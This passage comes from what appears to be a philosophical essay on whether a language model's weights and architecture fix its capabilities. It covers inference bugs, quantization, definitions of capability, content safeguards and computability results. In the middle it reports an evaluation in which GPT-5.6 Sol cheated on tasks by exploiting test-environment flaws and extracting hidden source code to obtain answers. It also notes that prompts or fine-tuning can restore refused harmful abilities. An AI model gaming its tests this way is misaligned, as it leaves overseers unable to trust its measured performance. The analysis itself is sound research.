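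The first sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. The second gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions.

The third bug came from mixed precision. The models compute probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, had switched some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When it fixed the precision problem the following August and removed the workaround, it exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared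 only at certain batch sizes, and it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A system can evidently produce wrong tokens fairly often and still pass a test of what it can do. (In a later episode, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes, the cause was in the products built around the model and the servers were working normally.)

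### Rounding the weights themselves

The rounding described so far occurs in calculations with the weights, but *quantization* rounds the weights themselves so that the model takes up less memory and costs less to run. Four bits can represent only 16 values. One common method gives a group of weights a shared scale and rounds each weight to a whole multiple of it. With a scale of 0.1, four weights might change as follows.

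| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.47 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Whole number in the file | 1 | −5 | 3 | 7 |
| Weight after rounding | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If all four inputs are 1, the weighted sum drops from 0.68 to 0.60.

Quantizing a model rounds its weights. If weights are numbers, the rounded weights are different weights, so a quantized model that does worse than the original is not a counterexample to the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities. Rounding usually changes a network's function, unlike the rescalings that leave it unchanged. But four bits can hold the nine weights of the exclusive-or network exactly, because they are small whole numbers, so quantizing that network to four bits need not change its function.

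A provider may sell a quantized model under the original model's name. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may do so without telling anyone. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) classes a vendor that runs the claimed weights with different kernels or batching as honest but deviating, and puts undisclosed quantization in a separate class.

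The difference can be hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a statistical test to tell a model from its 4-bit version. For each prompt, the test checks how the provider's answer ranks among several from a trusted copy. But rounding can also do serious damage. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines broken quantized models in public collections, and cites research in which quantization triggered malicious behaviour. If the rounded and unrounded weights count as the same, then the same weights can be safe in one file and malicious in another.

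The number of bits per weight does not show which version of a model is the original. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that Moonshot fine-tuned a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4-bit precision. Its 4-bit weights are therefore the intended ones. The precision of the weights is also separate from the precision of the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues built a system that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates with them in 32, which changes the outputs without changing the weights.

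### Function or machine

One of two ways to fit all this into the argument is to say that the claim is about the core function, and that everything else in this section is a fault in computing it. A pocket calculator with a worn key gives wrong sums, but this does not show that 7 + 5 has more than one answer. On this reading, the first step of the argument holds, because its proof assumed exact arithmetic.

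A drawback of this reading is that no computer carries out the core function exactly. The behaviour in step 2 becomes what an ideal machine would output, and every test of a real model gives only indirect evidence of it. Defenders of this reading also have to say how close a real machine must come. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and requires them to be equivalent, meaning that users should get answers of the same quality. That is a sensible goal for a company, but using it as the standard here would make the claim circular. If a machine counts as running the model correctly only when it shows the right capabilities, then all correct machines show the same capabilities by definition.

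A numerical standard avoids the circularity. *Token Arena* (2026) compares a provider's probabilities with the developer's own on 1,024 fixed prompts and calls the provider "faithful" if a score based on the difference is at least 99.5 out of 100. This leaves open whether two systems that close always have the same capabilities, and small differences can matter. In some kinds of training, one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to adjust the weights, and the method assumes that both give the same probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the two programs rounded differently, and training collapsed partway through unless it included a correction. Training went smoothly without the correction when both programs did the arithmetic identically.

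The other reading is that only machines have behaviour. A function produces no output until something computes it, so the factors that determine behaviour include precision, kernels and hardware as well as the weights. This fits the evidence well, since Thinking Machines Lab's server gives the same outputs whenever the whole set of requests is the same.

But this reading makes the base very large. It has to include batch size, so a model's behaviour depends partly on how many other people are using the service, and supervenience is no longer local. To cover Anthropic's third fault, the base would also have to include whether somebody had switched on a debugging tool. Li, He and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that routes requests between providers, argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that customers really use a "service object", whose definition includes the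 provider, the price list and the time of measurement. That may be what a customer needs to know about, but we learn almost nothing about a network from the claim that such an object fixes its own behaviour. Someone who copied the weights to another data centre would also not necessarily have copied the model's abilities.

The first reading suits a claim about capabilities better, but it needs a numerical tolerance and requires dropping step 2 as it stands. At temperature zero, weights and architecture do not fix which answer a real system prints. They may still fix, to a good approximation, how often a well-run system answers a given kind of question correctly, and the wide agreement among providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports this. However, the reference in that comparison was itself just another machine, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

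## Capability: what it means that a model can do something

According to the third step of the argument, a capability is a pattern in possible behaviour. This leaves open which patterns count as capabilities and which behaviours count as possible. Harding and Sharadin try to settle both questions by drawing on philosophical work on human abilities.

### Queries, successes and conditions

The running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To find out, somebody has to choose vases to show him and decide what counts as a correct answer. Each vase is a *query*, and the rule for marking his answer is the *success condition*. The lighting, the time he gets with each vase and whether he may touch the glaze are background conditions.

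If the question is whether a language model can add, a query is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. A *prompting strategy*, which is one of the background conditions, turns the pair into a text input such as "What is 23 + 34?" Different strategies turn the same query into different inputs, and the model may succeed on some of them and fail on others.

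Choosing the queries and the success condition defines the ability. If Kevin sees only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his answers are weak evidence of how well he would do with Ming vases, unless the two kinds are much alike. A fixed set of queries with a scoring rule is a *benchmark*. Harding and Sharadin don't define capabilities by benchmarks, because most abilities don't have one, and some, such as writing beautiful poetry, may never have one that people accept.

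### Reliable success under some conditions

A single query isn't good evidence of whether a model can do something, because the model could succeed by luck or fail an item that it is able to solve. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several reasons for such failures: random variation in the model's output, an ambiguous question, or a fault in the software that reads its answer. The paper therefore treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items.

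Harding and Sharadin show why luck matters with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could output anything a real language model outputs, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. If "can" only meant that a correct output was possible, UNIFORM could do everything that anybody can do in text. So could any ordinary language model that samples from its whole vocabulary, because the formula that converts scores into probabilities never gives a token zero probability.

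An account of capability needs a threshold for how often the model must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) uses two thresholds. A model can reliably solve a problem if its probability of success is at least δ, and the problem is out of its reach if that probability is below some tiny number ε. Between the two are problems that it solves sometimes. The weights do not determine what δ should be. Someone who needs a translator may want it to succeed nineteen times out of twenty. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, even one success may be a worry.

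Requiring reliable success under one particular set of conditions would be too strict, however. Kevin doesn't lose his eye for forgeries when somebody dims the lights. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability *competence* and what a person manages on a given occasion *performance*. A language model may fail at a task when the prompt contains only the question, and succeed when it also contains a few solved examples. Harding and Sharadin take the ability to be present both times. They describe an "orthodox" analysis that allows for this, and they suspect that most people in machine learning hold it without having stated it:

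A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X.

Comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may handicap the other. On the orthodox analysis, evaluators should look for the best conditions for each model.

The definition is precise enough to check whether the argument works. Let S be the range of background conditions that somebody allows, Q the set of queries, and p(B, q) the probability of success on query q under conditions B. Then the model has the capability if

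for some B in S, p(B, q) ≥ δ for nearly all q in Q.

As long as success depends only on the output, the core function and B together determine p(B, q). So if two models have the same weights and architecture, either both count as capable or neither does, provided that S, Q, δ and the success condition are the same for both. This holds even if one of them currently has a bad prompt or a poor harness, because the definition already ranges over every condition in S. Weights and architecture therefore fix capability only relative to these four choices, which can't be determined from the weights.

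Which capabilities a network has depends heavily on the choice of S. If S includes a harness that ignores the network and runs a calculator, then every network counts as able to add. Results about what a network could compute with unlimited steps and memory raise a subtler version of the same problem.

### Right answers by accident

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis because a model can succeed without doing the task. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The answer is right, but the model has only followed an instruction. A prompting strategy that always put the correct sum into the instruction would make the model succeed on every pair of numbers, and the orthodox analysis would count it as able to add. Similarly, Kevin might do well because he has memorised these vases and their labels, or because he picks out the most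 worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries.

This happens with real models. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. A study that Harding and Sharadin cite traced most of its success to shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped. Another study found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset for testing causal reasoning.

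By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to. They say a model is "trying" to do X when its output is best explained as directed at X, without claiming that models have intentions.

They also propose a behavioural test for it. If an output is directed at adding two numbers, changing the numbers should change the output, but changing only the wording should not. One would expect the following results for the question "What is 23 + 34?" with and without an instruction in front.

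| Instruction before the question | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer changes to 58 | Answer stays 57 |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57." | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 |
| "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60." | Answer may change | Answer may change |

Only the first row passes. In the second row, the output stays the same despite a relevant change, and in the third, it may change in response to an irrelevant one.

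Harding and Sharadin's test needs a small correction because, as worded, it requires any change to the query to change the output. A model that really adds will still output 57 when 23 + 34 is changed to 24 + 33, so the test should use only changes that alter the correct answer.

To measure an ability, evaluators would discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task and count successes among the rest. Suppose a model receives 100 sums, responds to 40 of them with a poem, and answers 57 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score is 57%, but its score on the sums it attempted is 95%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as evaluators discard more outputs.

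They also concede that the behavioural test is only one way to apply their definition. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the right answer, so the second half of the test can't be applied. And no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that give the same outputs in all conditions. Telling them apart might require looking at the computation inside the network.

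If inner workings matter, two networks with the same core function could differ in capability. One might add, while the other looks up each sum in an enormous table. (Harding and Sharadin lean against this view. They think it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is.) But the two networks would have different weights or a different architecture, so a difference in their capabilities would not refute the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities. It would mean only that the core function alone does not fix them.

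A model trained on the test answers may have only memorised them, so what it saw in training is useful evidence of whether it is adding or remembering. But training history does not determine which of the two it is doing. Suppose two training runs, one with the answers and one without, somehow ended in exactly the same weights. The two networks would work in the same way inside and respond in the same way to every input, so under Harding and Sharadin's definition they would have the same capabilities.

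### A model that never tries

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts the weights according to which outputs people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves harmful abilities in place but makes the model much less likely to try to use them. Carefully worded prompts, or a little more fine-tuning, can bring the behaviour back.

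They then raise a difficulty for their own account. Suppose the training had worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the definition would then count it as able.

Harding and Sharadin borrow a solution to this problem from philosophers' work on human abilities. The model must also have some action *practically available* to it that would lead to success if tried. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. If that probability is negligible under all conditions, the model no longer has the ability.

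This gives the right answer but makes the account less elegant. The probability is never exactly zero when a model samples from its whole vocabulary, so somebody has to decide what counts as negligible, which adds another threshold like ε. Either answer is consistent with the claim about weights. The training changed the weights, so the model's capabilities may differ before and after it.

### Choosing what counts as success

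If we read the exclusive-or network's output so that 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no", the output means "yes" when the two inputs are the same, which is the opposite function. Swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs as well makes no further difference. It does make a difference for the variant with −1 in place of −2, which computes "or" under the original reading and "and" when 0 and 1 are swapped in both the inputs and the output.

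The nine weights and the numbers the network produces are the same under either reading, but whether it "can compute exclusive-or" also depends on how those numbers are labeled. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has argued more generally that the physical facts about a device can fit several computations equally well, and that what its states represent determines which one it performs. A language model's outputs are harder to reinterpret because English words already have meanings, but people still have to decide which outputs count as doing the task.

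That decision made a very large difference in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models over a hundred software tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*, which is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment as cheating, along with using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

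| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same model and data. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

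The three scoring rules measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes the scoring program, which is a kind of ability but not the ability to do the tasks. Counting it as failure measures how often the model completes a task by permitted means, which depends on its tendency to cheat as well as its skill. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so this number could change even if the weights did not.

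Harding and Sharadin's definition supports the middle row. A run in which the model steals the answer is not directed at solving the problem, so evaluators should set it aside. But discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and with an interval from 13 hours to well over a year. It could also overstate the model's ability, if the model cheats mainly when it would otherwise fail. The definition may describe the ability correctly but be of little help in measuring it.

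### Keys, locks and patched software

Under all these definitions, evaluators can judge success from the output. But success often also depends on the world, which makes it less clear that a capability belongs to the model alone.

A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because it would break if somebody hit it. Philosophers call such properties *dispositions*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability" and "capability" among the words for them. Many philosophers hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, so that perfect duplicates share them whatever their surroundings. If that is right and capabilities are dispositions of the network, two copies of a network always have the same capabilities.

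Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples, from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open a certain door. If somebody changes the lock, the key loses its power to open the door, even though the key itself is exactly as it was.

A model can also lose an ability without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a cybersecurity test based on Firefox 147, one version of a web browser. A model that can break into the current version of Firefox may be unable to do so after the next update. Anthropic also gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. A model that could correctly name a country's leader in June may get the name wrong after an election, unless its prompt includes the news.

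These cases count more strongly against the claim than the earlier example of Australia's capital, which compared two possible worlds. Here, two copies of the same file in the same world can do different things because somebody runs one of them a year later. If such abilities count as capabilities, then capabilities don't supervene even weakly on weights and architecture.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the key keeps its disposition. It would still open the door if somebody put the old lock back, just as a glass in a cupboard would break if somebody hit it. The key has this disposition because of its shape and solidity, and changing the lock affects neither.

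The problem with this reply is that it gives every key the disposition to open every door, since any key would open a door fitted with a matching lock. Park's remark about shape suggests a better answer, which is to describe the ability without mentioning the door. The key can open locks whose pins are in a certain arrangement. It has this ability both before and after the change, but the door no longer has such a lock. David Lewis similarly notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and jointly produce the result. Changing the lock removes the lock's disposition but not the key's.

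We can redescribe a model's abilities in the same way. After the update, the model can still exploit the flaw in Firefox 147 on any computer that still runs it. After the election, it can still name the person who was in office in June 2026. These are *narrow* abilities, whose descriptions don't refer to the model's current surroundings. "Breaking into Firefox" and "naming the current leader" are *wide* abilities, which combine a narrow ability with a fact about the world. Weights and architecture can fix only the narrow abilities.

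Defenders of the claim can reasonably accept this, but the claim then leaves out much of what people want to know. A hospital that asks whether a model can break into its computers is asking about the software the hospital runs today. Some abilities also have no convenient narrow description. Whether a model can beat the best human Go player depends on how well that player plays. A narrow version of this ability would exist, but nobody would ever state it, because that would require spelling out how the opponent plays.

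### One set of weights under two names

Something external can also stop a disposition from showing without removing it, which philosophers call *masking*. A vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile. Similarly, a tennis player who has left her racket at home can still play tennis in one sense but not in another. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to content filters, the programs that block unwanted outputs. If a filter caught every harmful output, the model would keep its *generic* ability to produce such outputs but lack the *deployment-specific* ability, meaning the ability under the conditions in which people use the model.

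Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one language model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The two configurations appear to be a counterexample to the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities.

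Whether they really are one depends on the sense of "capability". In the deployment-specific sense they differ, since a vetted biologist can get help from Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1 would block. In the generic sense they have the same capabilities, and the safeguards mask some of them. Anthropic uses the generic sense when it explains that it tests Mythos 5.1 to see the model's "underlying capabilities". (It describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in others. If some remain, they may mask something in these tests as well.)

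The safeguards on the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, did more than block answers. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain topics, the system returned a response from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but the share could be far higher in tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and gives a fallback rate of 100% for one benchmark, ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score for Fable 5 would therefore have been evidence about Opus 4.8's weights rather than Fable 5's.

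This causes trouble for Harding and Sharadin's rule that whatever stays the same in all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. A language model nearly always runs with the tokenizer it had in training, but they leave the tokenizer out because other researchers improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the software split up the text. An outside tester with access only to Fable 5 could not switch off its safeguards, so they were a fixed feature in all of that tester's evaluations. For Anthropic, which could test with and without them, they were a background condition. The safeguards are outside the model if "all evaluations" means everybody's, but if it means all those that a given tester can run, the boundary of the model depends on who is testing it.

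The concession that an elaborate harness can make a new model might also apply to a service that passes some requests to a second network. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then be two different models, and redefining what counts as the model would have removed another counterexample to the claim that weights and architecture fix a system's capabilities.

It isn't always obvious whether an obstacle masks an ability or removes it. In another of McKitrick's examples, enemy aircraft could destroy a city until somebody builds a defence system outside it that shoots down every attacker. She concludes that the city is no longer vulnerable. Park replies that it is still vulnerable, because it would suffer if somebody destroyed the defences. McKitrick seems closer to how people talk about this example, although hardly anyone would say that bubble wrap stops a vase from being fragile. People usually take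 the surroundings into account when they call something vulnerable, but not when they call it fragile. They can use "capable" either way, so Anthropic can describe Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as equally capable while a customer who needs one of the blocked tasks reasonably disagrees.

### Model and system in safety and law

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would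 have to stop it from writing any emails.

This is an argument about supervenience, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't put it that way. Two people could send the same prompt to the same weights and get the same email, which one could use for marketing and the other for fraud. Safety then differs although the weights, prompt and output are the same. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that nothing available to the model shows whether the person in the picture has agreed.

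The argument is convincing for misuse of this kind, but it doesn't extend to capabilities. It depends on the model being able to write a persuasive email, and that ability is the same in the honest case and the criminal one. A broader ability, such as getting past a company's defences against fraud, does vary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend improving those defences, including email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Better scanners would make phishing with a given model less effective without changing its weights.

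Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings. This is compatible with the claim that safety depends on context. Whether a key opens a door depends on the lock, but filing down the key is still a good way to stop it from opening the door. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the two approaches as separate traditions. Traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while people who work on the most advanced AI models usually ask what a model might do in any application, such as explain how to make a bomb.

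Developers' lists of dangerous capabilities mix narrow and wide abilities. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached a level it calls CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor were more sceptical in 2024, arguing that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Whether a model meets CB-1 depends partly on its users, because how much it helps them depends on what they already know and what else they could consult. The same weights could therefore meet the definition in one decade and fail it in another. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what users can do with a model from what the model itself can do.

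The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI apply to systems and depend on their intended purpose, so the same model could be part of a high-risk program that screens job applicants and a low-risk one that suggests recipes. But the Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform many different tasks competently, regardless of how the developer puts it on the market. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 look like one model in two systems by these definitions.

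The Act therefore treats capability as a property of the model and most risks as depending on use, which is close to the division between narrow and wide abilities. It doesn't always keep to this division, because its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which depends mainly on how capable a model is. An annex lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this group. The list includes the number of parameters, but also the tools the model has access to and its number of registered users.

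## Computing resources: what steps, memory and tools add to fixed weights

Whether a model can do something depends on which conditions are allowed. Two of the most important are how many steps the model may take and how much text it may store, and computer scientists have proved many results about both.

### The limit of a single pass

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using only the output of the layer below. A longer prompt gives every layer more work but doesn't add layers. A network with 60 layers goes through 60 stages of calculation in sequence, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

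Theorists compare this with a *circuit*, a set of simple components called gates, wired together without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results of this comparison.

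The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Some of these problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers, are not easy.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. This limit comes from the architecture and applies to every setting of the weights, so training can't remove it.

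### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to say where each cup ends up.

| Swap | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, cup A would be in position 2 after them instead of position 3.

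Working down the table takes as many steps as there are swaps. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, simultaneously, and then repeatedly combine the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer's number of layers stays the same. Most theorists believe that no circuit of constant depth and reasonable size can solve this problem for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer that answers in one pass fails once the list is long enough, though a large one might still handle quite long lists.

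In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each move can rearrange all five items. In most tests, networks that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Networks that first wrote down the arrangement after each move solved the task well.

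The second group had also seen all the intermediate arrangements in training. To check whether this extra information explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained a third group to output the intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back. The third group did not solve the task either. It did do well on a task in TC⁰, which was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, when the lists were of moderate length.

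### What written steps add

A model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass needed all its layers to compute. Engineers call intermediate steps written this way a *chain of thought*.

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. For example, a circuit's first gate might apply NOT to x₁, and its second might apply AND to that result and x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the transformer first writes 1, the output of NOT. In the next pass, its attention mechanism fetches this 1 and x₂, the following layer computes AND, and the transformer writes 1 again. The weights that encode each token's position in the text also store the circuit's wiring.

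The gain depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal obtain the following results.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need a working memory of about log n |
| About n | At least every problem that needs one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the five cups |
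| About n² | At least the problem of whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of n |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. A quadratic number of steps, n², is a million, each a full pass through the network. They acknowledge that this is probably impractical for a large model.

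The content of the steps matters too. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model wrote as many dots as the problem would have needed real steps, then answered, and did no better than when it answered immediately. Their theory explains this, because a dot carries no result back to the model's first layer.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. A real model has a limited context window, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle a large enough table could hold all its answers. The theorems are therefore best read as describing how difficulty grows with input length. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail.

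Precision also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow slowly with the text, in proportion to the logarithm of its length. That is just enough to number the positions, and for a million tokens it comes to about 20 bits. Li and colleagues also consider a fixed number of bits, with rounding after every addition, as in real computers. The limit for a single pass is then stricter, because the equivalent circuits have no majority gates. Such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. (With only two digits this is exclusive-or, which nine weights can compute.)

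The positive results need further assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal make small changes to the standard design, for instance in how the network rescales its intermediate numbers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Both papers show only that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training would find those weights, and a given trained model may not have them.

The negative results are more useful for judging whether weights and architecture fix capabilities. Suppose a network reliably tracks the cups by writing down each arrangement. A copy limited to one output token has to answer in a single pass, so if the theorists' belief is correct, it must fail on long enough lists. The copy has the same weights and architecture as the original but a smaller token budget. So if a capability is what a model can do within its actual budget, weights and architecture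 do not fix it.

### A fixed model as a universal computer

A *Turing machine* is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which of a few internal states the machine enters next. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, it can therefore carry out every possible computation.

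A language model alone is not computationally universal. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, if its input is limited and it always gives the same output for the same input. He added external memory to an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights, to try to simulate a known universal machine with 15 states and two tape symbols.

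The memory holds the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. In each cycle, a short program fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the text to the model. The model's output specifies what to store and which prompt to use next. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads 0, it should write 0, move right and go to state B. If it reads 1, it should write 1, move right and stay in A. Schuurmans restricted the surrounding program to very simple text matching and counting, so that the program would not do the computation by itself.

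This result combines a proof with a check on one model. The proof shows by induction that if the model gives the right output in every case that can arise, the whole system imitates the universal machine for any number of steps. For the check, Schuurmans ran all 29 cases at temperature zero and printed the output. He describes the behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results with "if, then, else" instructions.

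In each cycle, the model only picks one of at most two strings, depending on whether a digit is 1. A lookup table with 30 entries could do the same. The system is universal because it combines this lookup with unlimited memory and a loop.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the separate memory with the text itself. The software gives the model two symbols from the beginning of the text, adds the model's output to the end, moves along by one symbol and repeats, so the model later receives its own output as input. They prove that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, and that 2,027 rules are enough for a universal one. They then put all the rules into a single system prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked that the model applied each rule correctly. Here too, the general result is proved, while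 the claim about Gemini rests on a finite set of tests.

Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided", which is a little generous, because other software has to store a text that can grow far beyond the context window and track the current position in it. Ordinary chatbots also don't read text in this order. Sixteen of the rules require the model to write two symbols instead of one, since otherwise the text could never get longer and the system would not be universal.

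It is also very slow. By their count, moving the head one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, where n is the length of the stored text. For 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls. One wrong symbol could ruin the computation, and even at temperature zero, servers don't always return the same output for the same input.

### The program in the prompt

These results create a dilemma for anyone who says that weights and architecture fix capabilities.

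On the orthodox analysis, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. If any prompt and any harness are allowed, gemini-1.5-pro-001 can play chess as well as the best chess program, because somebody could write that program on the tape. For the same reason, it can do anything else a computer can do. Its weights and architecture would then fix its capabilities, but every other universal model would have the same capabilities, regardless of how good its ordinary answers are.

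Schuurmans and colleagues prove that their procedure is universal even with a 4-gram model, which is little more than a table of four-symbol sequences. They also conjecture, but have not been able to prove, that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer, and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. If the conjecture is true, then on the orthodox analysis with no limits, training gives a language model hardly any new capabilities, which suggests that something is wrong with the analysis.

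The obvious objection is that a model imitating a chess program contributes only the ability to follow simple rules, and everything specific to chess comes from the person who wrote the program in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test handles the similar, earlier case of a prompt that already contains the sum of 23 and 34, but it doesn't help here. A simulated chess program passes the test, because its moves depend on the position and not on the wording of the request.

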